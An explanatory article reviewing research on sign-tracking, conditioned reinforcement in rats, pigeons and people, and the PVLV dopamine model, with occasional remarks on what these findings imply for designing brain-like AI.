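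This result depends on storing values for separate objects. Reinforcement learning algorithms typically assign values to whole states, as the commentary *Learning what to approach* explains. When Lesaint and colleagues combined the planner with a standard algorithm of that kind, the simulated rats never became sign-trackers, however the two systems were weighted. Both systems eventually learned that the tray was the quicker route to food, so it made no difference which one had more influence on behavior.

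Lesaint and colleagues treat dopamine as the feature system's prediction error, so in their model flupenthixol stops that system from learning while the planner continues to learn. This reproduces the difference between the two bred lines. They chose the model's settings to match only the rats' approach behaviour, and the same settings also roughly reproduced the dopamine and drug results, which counts in the model's favour. But the planner also learns $R$ from a prediction error, the difference between the reward it receives and the reward it expected, and the model assumes that dopamine doesn't carry this error. If Roughley and Killcross are right that learning to go to the tray needs D1 receptors, that assumption is too strong.

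The model also fails to reproduce Saunders and Robinson's result on the first trial. In the simulation, a drug that acts only on prediction errors cannot weaken the lever's attraction until the rat has had time to relearn the lever's value. Because the simulated rat must always do something, blocking sign-tracking also makes it visit the tray more, whereas many real rats did nothing.

The model has no feeding reflexes, which makes it informative about brain-like AGI. The simulated rat prefers the lever to a quicker route to food only because of what it has learned and how it combines the two systems. A machine with the same arrangement could develop a similar preference, although in this model the programmers supplied the list of objects and decided which object each action was directed at.

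### Why the food tray loses value between trials

The lever is present only when food is about to arrive, but the tray is there all the time. Rats visit it between trials and find it empty. The model represents these disappointments by reducing the tray's value by a fraction $u$ before each new trial:

$$V(\text{tray}) \leftarrow (1-u)\,V(\text{tray})$$

This explains why the goal-trackers' dopamine response to food persists. The tray's value stays below the food's, so each pellet is better than predicted and the prediction error at the time of food never disappears. With the lever, the error can disappear because the lever's value can rise to match the food's.

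It also follows that the interval between trials should affect behaviour, because a longer wait gives rats more time to find the tray empty. Consider a simulated rat that always goes to the lever first and updates the tray's value only when it eats. With a learning rate $\alpha$ of 0.03, the value settles where the gain from eating equals the loss between trials:

$$V = (1-u)\,[V + \alpha(1-V)]$$

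$V$ settles at about 0.21 if the tray loses 10% of its value between trials, and at about 0.75 if it loses only 1%. For the rat in the table with a weight of 0.9, raising the tray's value from 0.2 to 0.75 brings the tray's combined value to 0.675, which is higher than the lever's 0.617. The rat then chooses the tray about 60% of the time, so it changes from a strong sign-tracker to a moderate goal-tracker even though its weight stays the same.

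Lee, Gentry and colleagues tested the prediction in rats in *Manipulating the revision of reward value during the intertrial interval* (2018). For ten days, they trained seven rats with an average of 60 seconds between trials and 12 rats with an average of 120 seconds. The 120-second rats spent more time with their heads in the tray between trials (15.1 seconds against 6.8) and sign-tracked significantly more. They also released more dopamine, both at the lever and at the food. In the 60-second group, dopamine at the time of food was no higher than at baseline, as expected of a prediction error once an animal has learned.

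This weakens the argument that goal-trackers' dopamine cannot be a prediction error, because the unusual response to food may have come from the long interval. However, most of the tests treated sessions from the same rat as independent. When Lee and colleagues averaged by rat, the differences in dopamine between the groups were significant only on a one-sided test. They also report that the response to food in the 60-second group fell significantly with training, but the statistic they give ($t = 1.14$ with 59 degrees of freedom) is far too small to be significant, so either it is a misprint or the fall is not established.

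The 60-second rats were not simply goal-trackers either. They favoured the tray early in training, but later they typically visited it for about two seconds when the lever appeared and then went to the lever. The original model allows only one choice per trial, so it cannot reproduce this switch. When *Impacts of inter-trial interval duration* gave the simulated rats a second choice, they did the opposite, moving towards the tray as food delivery approached.

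The same paper found that the original model did not fully predict the dopamine results either. When a rat has gone to the lever, the original model compares the food with the lever's value, so the length of the interval should barely affect the response to food. The simulations matched the data only when eating updated the tray's value, which is a reasonable change to the model but was made after the experiment.

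The effect of the interval may have other explanations. Lee and colleagues note that dopamine responses to food are larger after longer delays, and that uncertainty about reward increases sign-tracking. *The Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Conditioned Behavior* (2025) also found marked sign-tracking with long intervals, and suggests that rats may get used to a lever that appears frequently and so notice it less. Lesaint and colleagues proposed a cleaner test, in which the interval stays the same but the tray is removed between trials. If empty visits lower the tray's value, rats should then goal-track more.

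### Sign-tracking in people

There is much less evidence from people. *Individual differences in the influence of task-irrelevant Pavlovian cues on human behavior* (2015) compared a sign-tracking group with a goal-tracking group on a task that included irrelevant reward cues. Participants had separately learned which response earned each reward. When a cue appeared, the sign-tracking group was more likely than the goal-tracking group to make the response that had earned the same reward, even though that reward was no longer available. The difference appeared early in the test and remained stable.

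This resembles how a "hot" cue spurs an animal to seek the reward. The paper attributes the difference to greater incentive salience in the sign-tracking group. But a cue might also prompt the matching response by reminding people of a particular reward, even if the cue itself isn't attractive. The participants were also responding for the reward, not for the cue. An experiment closer to the one with rats would let people work just to see the cue.

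## Will animals work for a cue alone?

The day after the rats' last Pavlovian session, experimenters test whether they will nose-poke just to see a lever. In the version that *Incentive salience attribution, “sensation-seeking” and “novelty-seeking” are independent traits* (2019) describes, the experimenters replace the food cup with the lever, which sits between two ports. Each poke into the active port extends the lever for two seconds. The session lasts 40 minutes.

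### Why the action should be new

Older experiments tested whether a cue could keep an existing action going. Bugelski (1938) taught rats to press a bar that clicked and delivered food, then stopped the food. Rats that still heard the click pressed more times before giving up than rats that didn't. The click may have rewarded them, but it also made the new situation sound like the old one, so they may just have taken longer to notice that the food had stopped. B. F. Skinner remarks, in a passage reproduced in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Upon Further Reflection. Chapter 11*, that a reinforcer's role is easier to see when it shapes behaviour than when it maintains it.

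Nose-poking avoids this problem because food has never followed a poke. A rat first pokes while exploring, the lever appears, and the rat then pokes more often. If the lever's appearance causes the increase, it has reinforced poking, just as food reinforces pressing when a rat learns to press for pellets.

Two other explanations remain. Rats will work a little for almost any change in a dull box, so they might work for the lever just because it moves. The active port is also where the lever was during training, and a sign-tracker that has spent days visiting that spot may return there out of habit. Comparison with control rats that saw the lever and the food at unrelated times addresses the first explanation, but it addresses the second less well because those rats never learned to visit the lever.

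### How hard do rats work?

Robinson and Flagel (2009) gave ordinary laboratory rats a test of this kind and found that the lever was a stronger reinforcer for sign-trackers than for goal-trackers. Flagel and colleagues later gave the test to their two bred lines, using nine or ten trained rats and nine controls from each. In both lines, the trained rats poked the active port more than the controls did. The evidence that this effect was larger in the sign-tracking line was modest ($P = 0.04$; chance would produce a difference at least this large about one time in 25).

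King, Tripi and colleagues found the same difference in a far larger sample of 1,528 rats from a genetically varied stock (*Sensitivity to food and cocaine cues are independent traits*, 2021). Sign-trackers, goal-trackers and intermediates all learned to poke for the lever, and sign-trackers poked most. A rat's sign-tracking score accounted for much of the variation in how often it pressed the lever each time the lever appeared (38% among males and 48% among females), but much less of the variation in poking.

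King and colleagues regard presses per appearance as the most direct measure of the lever's incentive value. But rats also got high sign-tracking scores by pressing the lever, so a strong correlation between presses and scores is unsurprising. Poking is better evidence because it is a different action, and its weaker correlation with the scores suggests that approaching a cue and working for it are only partly the same trait.

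The kind of cue matters too. *The Form of a Conditioned Stimulus* (2014) compared a lever with a tone. Sign-trackers worked harder than goal-trackers for the lever, but the two types worked equally hard for the tone. A rat can't bite a tone, so perhaps sign-trackers did some of their extra work for the chance to bite the lever. However, only seven of the 47 rats first classified were goal-trackers, which is too few to show that the two types are equally motivated by the tone.

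### Flashes and tokens

Cues can also sustain a lot of work when food is rare. On a second-order schedule, the animal completes a stretch of work to earn a brief cue, and has to complete several stretches to earn food. For example, if the first peck after two minutes produces a flash, and food comes with every tenth flash, a pigeon works for about 20 minutes per meal. Kelleher used this kind of schedule in a 1966 experiment summarised in Behaviorist Book Club's *Conditioned reinforcement in second-order schedules*. A 0.7-second light at the end of each stretch kept pigeons pecking through long periods without food.

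The flash might reward the pecks, or it might show the bird its progress. A 1978 experiment, also summarised by Behaviorist Book Club, was designed to separate these effects. Brief cues that had accompanied food raised the rate of pecking, but the increase was smaller when the cues no longer depended on the bird's pecks. A flash that only marked progress should work equally well whether or not pecking produced it, so earning the cue seems to have mattered.

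Unlike a flash, a token can be kept and exchanged later. Wolfe (1936) taught chimpanzees to put poker chips into a vending machine that dispensed grapes. They then lifted a weighted handle to earn chips almost as readily as to earn grapes. They preferred these chips to brass ones that did not work in the machine. Cowles (1937) showed that chimpanzees would also learn new discriminations, such as which of two boxes to choose, when a correct choice earned only a chip that they could later exchange for food. They learned nearly as well with these chips as with food, and better than with chips they could not exchange.

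Wolfe also offered chimpanzees a choice between tokens for food and tokens for water, and they tended to choose the kind that suited their current need. A chimpanzee that wanted tokens for their own sake would have no reason to choose this way. The token studies are strong evidence that animals will work for a cue, but they suggest that the chimpanzees valued the tokens as a means of getting food or water.

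Pigeons also work for tokens. In *Pigeons' demand and preference for specific and generalized conditioned reinforcers*, Tan and Hackenberg (2015) let pigeons earn tokens whose colour determined whether they could be exchanged for food, water, or either. The experimenters raised the number of pecks required for each token and measured how many tokens the birds earned. Economists' standard demand curves accounted for over 90% of the variation in tokens earned.

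### Choosing less food with a better signal

An animal usually spends only effort to get a token or a lever, but pigeons will also give up food for a good signal. In one experiment, eight hungry pigeons chose between two white keys. A single peck turned the chosen key one of two colours for ten seconds, and then the trial ended with or without food.

| Key chosen | Colour that appeared | How often | Chance of food after it |
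|---|---|---|---|
| Signalled | A | 20% | 100% |
| Signalled | B | 80% | 0% |
| Unsignalled | C | 20% | 50% |
| Unsignalled | D | 80% | 50% |

The signalled key produced food on 20% of trials and the unsignalled key on 50%. By the twelfth session, the birds were choosing the signalled key 97% of the time, and on those trials they got 60% less food than the unsignalled key would have given them. After the experimenters swapped the sides, the birds followed the signals to the new side, and their preference reached 88%.

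The experimenters then kept the poorer option's overall payoff at 20% but changed its colours so that each led to food on 20% of trials and neither guaranteed it. The birds now chose that option only 12% of the time. They could evidently tell which option gave more food, so their earlier preference must have depended on the colour that guaranteed food.

A liking for information doesn't seem to explain why birds choose the signalled key. An animal learns most from a signal when food and no food are equally likely beforehand. Learning the outcome provides 1 bit of information if the chance of food is 50%, and about 0.72 bits if it is 20%. If pigeons were choosing for information, their preference for the signalled option should have been weaker in this experiment, where it gave food 20% of the time, than in an earlier one, where signalled food at 50% competed with unsignalled food at 75%. Instead,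 they chose the signalled option 97% of the time in this experiment and 69% in the earlier one. Roper and Zentall (1999) had found a similar pattern when the two options gave food equally often. Pigeons chose the signalled one 98% of the time when food was rare and 68% when it was common.

The other explanation is that the colour for certain food is a conditioned reinforcer. *Paradoxical choice and the reinforcing value of information* (2022) raises a difficulty with this, which is that the colour for no food ought to put the birds off by the same reasoning. We can see the problem by measuring how far each colour changes the bird's prospects. Colour A raises the chance of food by 80 percentage points and appears on a fifth of trials. Colour B lowers it by 20 points and appears on four fifths:

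$$0.2 \times 80 = 16 \qquad 0.8 \times 20 = 16$$

If pigeons weighed good and bad news equally, the two would cancel, and the birds would have no reason to prefer the key that gives less food. The explanation works only with the further assumption that pigeons give much more weight to good news.

The loss of food also occurs in other procedures. In *Gambling-like behavior in pigeons* (2017), birds earned about 51 rewards over five sessions when the jackpots were signaled, compared with about 92 when they were not.

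A pigeon that gives up food for a colour may only appear to pass the second of the four tests, pursuing the cue even when this reduces its reward. The colour always led to food, and the birds abandoned the option when the colour no longer signalled this. They may have remembered how reliably food followed the colour and neglected how seldom the colour appeared. A bird could make that mistake about how to get food without caring about the colour at all.

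### How much is a cue worth?

Edmund Fantino proposed in 1969 that a cue's power to reinforce depends on how much closer it brings food, compared with the wait the animal faced before. In the standard experiment, a pigeon pecks at two keys that are both available. Each key occasionally produces its own cue, and after a further delay that cue leads to food. Let $B_1$ and $B_2$ be the number of pecks at each key while the bird is waiting for a cue, $t_1$ and $t_2$ the delays from each cue to food, and $T$ the average total wait from the start. Then

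$$\frac{B_1}{B_2} = \frac{T - t_1}{T - t_2}$$

Suppose the initial waits on the two keys are equal and the bird waits an average of 30 seconds for either cue to appear. The first cue precedes food by 10 seconds and the second by 30. The two cues appear equally often, so the average delay after a cue is 20 seconds, and $T$ is $30 + 20 = 50$ seconds. The first cue therefore reduces the expected wait by 40 seconds and the second by 20, so the bird should peck the first key twice as often.

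Fantino's formula makes the bird's preference between cues depend on the initial wait. A simpler rule, which set a cue's value only by its delay to food, would predict a preference of three to one for the 10-second cue over the 30-second cue, because 10 is a third of 30, however long the bird had waited beforehand.

| Average wait for a cue | $T$ | Reduction, first cue | Reduction, second cue | Predicted share of pecks at first key |
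|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 25 s | 15 s | −5 s | 100% |
| 30 s | 50 s | 40 s | 20 s | 67% |
| 120 s | 140 s | 130 s | 110 s | 54% |

In the top row, the second cue means a longer wait than the bird could have expected at the start, so Fantino's theory predicts that the bird will peck only the first key. After a long initial wait, either cue means that food is much closer than it was at the start, and the difference between the cues matters little. Fantino's pigeons did show a weaker preference between the keys as the initial waits grew.

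The same reasoning may explain why pigeons choose an option that gives food less often. *Temporal context effects on suboptimal choice* (2024) uses the SiGN model ("signal for good news"), which also gives weight to signals of a shorter wait. The model predicts that pigeons will choose only the poorer, signalled option when a single peck brings up the signals, but will strongly prefer the richer option when they must wait an average of 30 seconds for the signals. On this account, the attraction of a signal depends on what the animal was expecting just before.

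Fantino's delay-reduction theory has trouble explaining the effect of how often a cue appears. In *Matching and Conditioned Reinforcement Rate*, Shahan, Podlesnik and Jimenez-Gomez (2006) let pigeons peck either of two keys to turn on a light that meant food was currently available. One key produced the light more often than the other, but neither affected how often food came. The birds divided their pecks roughly in proportion to how often each key produced the light. The theory has no term for this effect, because the rate of food had not changed.

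By contrast, *The effect of conditioned reinforcement rate on choice* (2007) reviews experiments in which extra cues appeared during the final delay before food. The extra cues did not make pigeons prefer the option that had them and, if anything, made them prefer the other option. The two results may be compatible. The extra cues appeared when the bird was already waiting for food and did not signal a shorter wait, whereas the light signaled that food was available when the bird had been uncertain. Perhaps more cues attract more pecks only if each cue signals that food is more likely or closer than it seemed before.

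People's choices have so far followed the rate of cues much less closely than pigeons' did. Morris, Vollmer and Dallery (2023), in *An evaluation of methods for studying the effects of conditioned reinforcement*, tried several versions of the light experiment with human participants and found this even in the version that worked best.

### Reinforcer or signpost?

Everything so far assumes that a cue can reinforce behavior, but some researchers doubt this. They think a cue acts as a signpost to food. In their view, a rat pokes to make the lever appear because the lever has marked the way to food, and the lever's appearance does not itself strengthen the poking.

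Davison and Baum (2006) tested whether a stimulus paired with food acts as a reinforcer or as a signpost to where food is likely. Pigeons pecked at two keys, and which key gave more food changed several times in a session. Pecks sometimes produced a brief stimulus instead of food. If the stimulus tended to come from the key that was currently richer, the birds favoured that key for a while after seeing it. If it tended to come from the poorer key, they moved to the other one. Whether the stimulus had been paired with food made little difference. The move to the other key is hard to explain if the stimulus was a reinforcer, which should increase whatever action just produced it, but easy to explain if it was a signpost.

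Food itself can have a similar effect. When Krägeloh, Davison and Elliffe (2005) changed the probability that the next food would come from the same key as the last, pigeons changed where they pecked just after eating. If that is a reason to deny that cues reinforce, it may also be a reason to doubt that food does, at least in the sense of strengthening the action that came before it. Many psychologists would therefore look for a flaw in the argument against cues as reinforcers.

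*Conditioned Reinforcement and Response Strength* (Shahan, 2010) examines whether cues make behaviour more persistent. When food has often followed an action, the action usually survives disruption better, for instance when the animal gets free food elsewhere. Psychologists call this resistance to change, and many take it as a measure of how strong the action is. If cues strengthen behaviour as food does, more frequent or better cues should also make it more persistent. Shahan finds that they appear not to, and explores the idea that cues are signposts, or means to an end. Yet his own experiment four years earlier had found that cues affect choice much as food does.

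The argument depends on how behavior is measured. *Reconceptualizing the Interaction of Behavior and Environment* (2024) points out that researchers have used "response strength" for the rate of an action, its persistence and how quickly it starts, often without saying whether they mean anything beyond the measurement. A cue might make a pigeon peck more often without making the pecking harder to disrupt. We could then conclude that the cue doesn't reinforce pecking only if we decided that reinforcement consists of persistence.

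There is also good evidence on the other side. Williams and Dunn (1991) trained animals on a task whose correct answers kept reversing. In one condition, half of the correct choices produced a tone and food, and the rest produced nothing, as errors did. In another, the remaining correct choices produced the tone without food. With these added tones, the animals learned each reversal with far fewer errors and much less food. Reinforcement explains this well, but the tone also signaled that a choice was correct, so it could have worked as a signpost.

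The results in Bell and Williams (2013), *Conditioned reinforcement in chain schedules when time to reinforcement is held constant*, are harder to explain by treating the cue as a signpost. Pigeons worked through three stages on the way to possible food. In some phases, the middle stage showed whether food would come at the end, and in others it did not. The overall chance of food and the time to reach it stayed the same. The first stage looked the same whether food was coming or not, so it could not guide the birds any better in one phase than another. They still pecked faster in the first stage during phases when the middle stage was informative. Three of the four birds pecked faster there than in the last stage, just before food. Bell and Williams attribute this to the middle cue acting as a reinforcer.

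Rats also seem to need more than an indirect link to food before they will work for a cue. In *Preconditioned cues have no value* (2017), rats first learned that cue A came before cue B, and then that B came before food. Animals trained this way commonly act as if A also predicted food, although the two have never occurred together. When the rats could press levers for cues, they pressed more for B than for a cue that had never led to food, but they did not press more for A than for its own control cue. If predicting food indirectly were enough, they should have pressed more for A, because A predicted B and B predicted food. However, A was tested first, when the rats had less practice with the levers, which may have made an effect slightly harder to detect.

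Animals probably work for a cue both as a means to a particular reward and for the cue's own value. Burke and colleagues (2008) damaged the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, in rats that could work for cues. According to *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2026), the damage affected the first kind of work but not the second. If the two are separable in the brain, it may be a mistake to ask which one explains conditioned reinforcement.

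Neither account alone implies that the cue is a goal. If the lever is a signpost to food, the rat's goal is food. If the lever is a reinforcer, its appearance makes the rat more likely to poke again, but the rat need not represent the lever as something worth getting. The lever is a goal only if the rat pokes because it expects the lever and wants it. Learning to poke is consistent with this, but the rat could also learn to poke if the lever's appearance simply strengthened whatever action came before it.

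### From means to ends in people

Many people would say that something they once did as a means has become an end in itself. In 1937, the American personality psychologist Gordon Allport made this a general principle, which he called functional autonomy. He argued that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but can become independent of them. A sailor who first went to sea to earn a living may long for the sea after he has become rich on land. A craftsman may keep doing careful work when his income no longer depends on it.

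These familiar cases don't show that a means has become an end. The sea also offered the sailor company, adventure and a skill to be proud of, and he may miss those. To establish functional autonomy, we would have to know that no reward, original or new, was sustaining the motive. Most people who take a bus to work for 30 years don't come to want the ride for its own sake, and Allport didn't give a mechanism that would predict which means become ends.

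Rigoli proposes that conditioned reinforcement turns a means into an end. In this theory, the reward function is the part of a planning mind that assigns a value to each outcome it imagines. An end has a value of its own in that function, while a pure means has a value of zero, however useful it is. Repeated pairing with a reward first gives the cue a stored value, much as in the Rescorla-Wagner rule. The planner then treats that stored value as part of the reward function, so when it imagines an action that produces the cue, the cue itself counts in the action's favour.

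Valuing a cue for its own sake could be useful, because a limited brain can't work out every route to food or safety. Someone who values money in this way can stop planning when a plan reaches money. An ordinary subgoal would also shorten the search, but it would be valued only as a means.

The second step is crucial because a stored value could also influence behaviour without passing through the planner. Rigoli's main evidence for this step is that rats still worked for a cue after experimenters had made the food unpleasant, and he calls the case that humans treat such cues as ends convincing. But no comparable experiment has shown that people still want a cue itself when they no longer want what it predicted. Rigoli says it is speculative how conditioned reinforcement could apply to an abstract end such as being generous or respecting tradition. One suggestion is that a person learns to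 value particular acts, such as attending services or wearing traditional clothes, and then infers a more general value behind them.

Rigoli thinks people can also acquire ends by imitation, without any reward. The best evidence comes from Greer and Singer-Dudek (2008), who gave children aged three to five a small plastic disc for each correct response on a task. At first the discs made no difference to their performance. The children then watched other children receive discs, without seeing what they had done to earn them. On a later task, the discs did improve performance. Rigoli argues that the disc had become an end, because the children had never experienced it together with any other reward.

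That argument rules out ordinary conditioned reinforcement, but the children might still have wanted the discs as a means to something else. A child who sees an adult handing out discs to others could reasonably suspect that they are useful, or that getting one pleases the adult. To test this, the experimenters could let the children discover that the discs can't be exchanged for anything and that no adult cares who has them, and then see whether the children still work for more.

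## How does PVLV give value to a predictor of reward?

A cue has to acquire value before it can reinforce anything. Rigoli's theory describes this step with little more than the Rescorla-Wagner rule. PVLV ("primary value, learned value", pronounced "Pavlov") explains it in much more detail and assigns each part of the process to a particular brain area.

O'Reilly, Frank and colleagues designed the model in *PVLV* (2007) to explain why, as an animal learns, the dopamine burst at the food fades and a new one appears at the cue. The Rescorla-Wagner rule accounts for the fading but not the new burst. They kept the rule for the food and added a second system for cues.

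### Two systems

The primary value (PV) system deals with the reward itself. One part of it responds, without training, whenever a hungry animal gets food. O'Reilly and colleagues identify this part with cells in the lateral hypothalamus that excite the dopamine cells. Another part learns when food is due and inhibits the dopamine cells at that time. They place it in the ventral striatum, a region that includes the nucleus accumbens. The excitation and inhibition cancel out if the food arrives on time, but if it doesn't arrive, only the inhibition remains and the dopamine cells pause.

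The learned value (LV) system learns which events, or cues, accompany reward, and it excites the dopamine cells as soon as a cue begins. In the 2007 version, this system is the central nucleus of the amygdala, a deep brain structure that is also important for fear. Of these areas, only the hypothalamus belongs to Byrnes's Steering Subsystem, so the programmer of a PVLV-like machine would specify the primary reward, and the machine would learn the cues.

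The dopamine burst at the cue can reinforce the actions that led to the cue. A child who has found cookies in a jar can learn to go to the jar and open it, because the sight of the cookies triggers dopamine before the child eats any. In PVLV, a cue becomes a conditioned reinforcer by triggering the same kind of burst as a primary reward.

The PV system learns by the Rescorla-Wagner rule, which it applies moment by moment instead of once per trial. Let $x_i$ be the activity of input $i$, which might be 1 while the lever is in view and 0 otherwise, and let $w_i$ be the strength, or weight, of that input's connection. The system's expectation of reward, $P$, and the change in each weight are

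$$P = \sum_i w_i x_i \qquad\qquad \Delta w_i = \varepsilon\,(r - P)\,x_i$$

where $r$ is the primary reward at that moment and $\varepsilon$ is the learning rate. One of the inputs has to act as a clock. The lever may be in view for eight seconds before the food arrives, and without a clock the PV system would expect food the whole time. O'Reilly and colleagues suggest that the cerebellum provides the timing, and they supply it to the model ready-made.

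### When can the LV system learn?

The LV system has its own weights. If $L$ is the value it gives to whatever the animal currently perceives, its learning rule is

$$\Delta w_i = \begin{cases} \varepsilon\,(r - L)\,x_i & \text{if } r > \theta \text{ or } P > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\theta$ is a threshold. The LV system can learn only when primary reward is present or when the PV system expects it. At all other times, its weights stay as they are.

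Without this gate, the cue's value would fall while the animal waited. Suppose the lever is in view for ten time steps, food worth 1 arrives on the last of them, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, the rate in the 2007 simulations. If the LV system learned at every step, it would learn nine times per trial that the lever comes without food and once that it comes with food. The lever's value would settle at about 0.12. With the gate, the system does not learn on the nine steps without food, and the value approaches 1.

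A different problem would arise if dopamine trained the LV system. The LV system triggers a dopamine burst when the lever appears. If that burst raised the lever's value, the next burst would be larger and raise it further. With a learning rate of 0.5, a value of 0.5 would grow to 0.75 and then to 1.13 without any food. O'Reilly and colleagues point out that the weights would quickly reach their maximum and extinction would become practically impossible. They avoid this loop by training the LV system on the primary reward, $r$, instead of dopamine. The burst triggered by the lever can still train other parts of the brain, such as those that control movement.

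The gate also stays open when the PV system predicts food that doesn't come, so a cue can lose value. But this works only if the LV system learns faster than the PV system. If the PV system stops predicting food first, the gate closes and the cue keeps its remaining value, which the LV system's learning rule can't correct until reward returns.

The LV system also has an inhibitory part, which learns the same values much more slowly, at a rate of 0.001. The burst at a cue depends on the difference between the fast value and the slow one. At these rates, the fast value gets halfway to its final level in about 14 rewarded trials and the slow one in about 700. A cue that has reliably predicted food for thousands of trials should therefore trigger a smaller burst than one the animal learned about recently. O'Reilly and colleagues included the slow part because a cue that always triggered a full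 burst would keep strengthening the same actions long after the animal had mastered them.

### How PVLV differs from temporal-difference learning

The standard explanation of the burst at the cue needs only one system. In temporal-difference (TD) learning, an agent estimates the future reward that will follow from each moment, and its prediction error is

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V_{t+1} - V_t$$

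where $V_t$ is the estimate for the current moment, $V_{t+1}$ is the estimate for the next, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. Surprise at the food raises the value of the moment just before it. On the next trial, the agent is surprised to reach that moment, which raises the value of the one before, and so on back to the cue.

This chain can break if the events between cue and reward keep changing. PVLV doesn't need the chain, because the cue is normally still present when the reward arrives and the LV system connects the two directly. A dog learns that a jingling leash means a walk even though its owner may first turn off the television, check email or go to the bathroom.

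O'Reilly and colleagues compared PVLV with a TD model in simulations with a random delay between cue and reward. Up to 3, 6 or 12 irrelevant stimuli appeared during the delay, and the chance of reward ranged from 10% to 100%. The TD model learned to respond to the cue when delays were short and reward was likely, but became unreliable when delays were longer or rewards rarer. PVLV still responded reliably with up to 12 irrelevant stimuli and a 10% chance of reward. They also cite a few experiments in which animals learned as well with variable delays as with fixed ones.

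The comparison used only the simplest form of TD, which favours PVLV somewhat. Other forms keep a fading trace of recent events, which lets a reward train the cue more directly. O'Reilly and colleagues don't deny that some version of TD could cope with the variability. Another argument against TD is that recordings available in 2007 had not reliably shown the dopamine burst moving backwards from food to cue. A trace weakens this argument too, because TD with a long enough trace doesn't predict much backward movement.

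PVLV can give value to a cue only if the cue, or a memory of it, is active when the reward arrives. If a tone stops several seconds before the food, another part of the brain has to keep a memory of the tone active so that the LV system can connect it with the reward. Animals do need the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex to learn across such gaps, but they can learn without them when the cue lasts until the reward.

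TD and PVLV also differ in how far value can spread. In TD, any surprise can change the value of the event before it, whether or not primary reward caused the surprise, so value can pass along a chain of predictors of any length. In the 2007 version of PVLV, a cue can acquire learned value of its own only if it is present when primary reward arrives or is due. An agent that learned by TD could therefore come to value something many steps away from its primary reward more easily than an agent that followed the 2007 rules. O'Reilly and colleagues report that they could not find any demonstration of conditioning beyond the second order. This supports the tighter limit, but it may only mean that few people had looked.

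### A separate expectation for each reward

*A Systems-Neuroscience Model of Phasic Dopamine* (Mollick, Hazy and colleagues, 2020) presents a rebuilt PVLV with much more anatomical detail. The table compares the two versions.

| Job | Brain area in 2007 | Brain area in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Learn which cues go with reward | Central amygdala | Basolateral and central amygdala |
| Trigger the burst at the cue | Central amygdala | Central amygdala, perhaps with help from "matrix" cells in the ventral striatum |
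| Cancel the burst at expected food | "Patch" cells in the ventral striatum | The same cells |
| Cause a pause when food fails to come | The same patch cells | The same patch cells, acting through the lateral habenula |

In the 2007 version, food and water would contribute to a single number. The 2020 version has separate units in the amygdala for each of four kinds of reward and four kinds of punishment. A cue that has preceded water activates the water unit, and one that has preceded food activates the food unit. The model adds these signals together only at the last stage, where they determine how strongly the dopamine cells fire.

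PVLV has two opposed sets of units for each reward, one for evidence that the reward is coming and one for evidence that it isn't. Bursts of dopamine strengthen the first set and pauses in dopamine strengthen the second. When food follows a cue on half the trials, the two sets balance so that the burst at the cue reflects the 50% chance. Because the evidence against a reward has its own units, the model can learn that food no longer follows a cue and still keep what it learned earlier.

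Representing rewards separately helps to explain an effect that a single value can't. Suppose an animal has learned that a light predicts chocolate milk. The experimenter then adds a tone to the light and switches to vanilla milk, which the animal likes equally well. The total value of the reward hasn't changed, so the Rescorla-Wagner rule predicts that the light will block learning about the tone. In some experiments, animals learn about the tone anyway, though other experiments have failed to find this effect. Mollick and colleagues reproduced the effect in their model, where the light still activated the chocolate unit while the vanilla milk activated the vanilla unit. The combined activity produced an extra burst of dopamine, which drove learning about the tone.

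An expectation of a particular reward would also help explain why Jenkins and Moore's pigeons pecked differently depending on whether the key signalled grain or water. The model doesn't simulate pecking, but it does contain the information needed to produce such a difference.

In this version, the cue also leads the orbitofrontal cortex to hold an expectation of the coming reward, which Mollick and colleagues describe as a goal state. The expectation lasts until the reward arrives and then clears. This explains why early food causes a burst but no pause at the usual time, since the animal has stopped waiting. The researchers supplied the cortex's signals to the model from outside rather than simulating the cortex.

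A cue in PVLV has value in that it triggers dopamine and can reinforce actions. But the goal state represents the water or food, and no part of the model represents the cue as something to obtain. A PVLV-like agent would need another mechanism before it could plan to get the cue for its own sake.

### The learning rule of 2020

Time in the new version advances in steps of 100 milliseconds. A typical trial has five of them. Nothing happens in the first, the cue appears in the second and stays on during the third, the reward arrives in the fourth, and both disappear in the fifth. After each step, the connection between a cue and an amygdala unit changes by

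$$\Delta w = \varepsilon\, x_{t-1}\,(1 + |\delta|)\,(y^{*} - y_{t-1})$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

- $\Delta w$ is the change in the strength of the connection.
- $\varepsilon$ is the learning rate.
- $x_{t-1}$ is the activity of the cue's input one step earlier.
- $\delta$ is the phasic dopamine signal, which is positive for a burst and negative for a pause, and $|\delta|$ is its size regardless of sign.
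- $y_{t-1}$ is the activity of the amygdala unit one step earlier.
- $y^{*}$ is the unit's activity now, including the effect of dopamine on it.

Dopamine therefore speeds up learning through $|\delta|$ and influences its direction through $y^{*}$, because a burst raises the activity of the units for a reward and lowers the activity of the units against it.

The rule solves both problems that the gate solved in the 2007 version. When the cue first appears, $x_{t-1}$ is still 0, so the cue's burst can't increase the cue's value. While the cue stays on and nothing else happens, the unit's activity doesn't change, so $y^{*} - y_{t-1}$ is zero and the value doesn't decrease. When the reward arrives, the unit's activity jumps while $x_{t-1}$ is 1, and the connection strengthens. Mollick and colleagues justify the one-step delay with evidence that animals generally don't learn about a cue that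 precedes the reward by less than about 50 milliseconds.

With the gate replaced, the new LV system allows second-order conditioning, which the old one could not produce by itself. If a light comes on before a trained tone, the light's input is already active when the tone triggers a dopamine burst, so the light can gain value from the tone alone.

### Does learning stop without dopamine?

Mollick and colleagues write that learning in the amygdala depends on at least some phasic dopamine. But in their formula, learning continues at its basic rate when $\delta$ is 0, because the factor $1 + |\delta|$ is then 1. The appendix only refers back to the same formula, so it doesn't resolve the conflict.

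The difference matters at the end of a trial. Suppose an animal has been trained until the food no longer triggers any dopamine. The cue alone raises the amygdala unit's activity to 0.9, and the food raises it to 1. With the printed formula, the cue's connection to the unit grows by $0.1\varepsilon$ when the food arrives. One step later, both cue and food are gone and the unit's activity drops from 1 to 0. The cue's input was active a moment before, so the connection shrinks by $\varepsilon$. The cue would therefore lose value every time the food arrived as expected.

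If the factor were $|\delta|$ alone, neither change would happen and the cue would keep its value, because there is no dopamine at either moment. Mollick and colleagues give this reason for making learning depend on dopamine, so their text probably reflects the model they intended better than the printed formula does. A separate setting in their software could also prevent the cue from losing its value.

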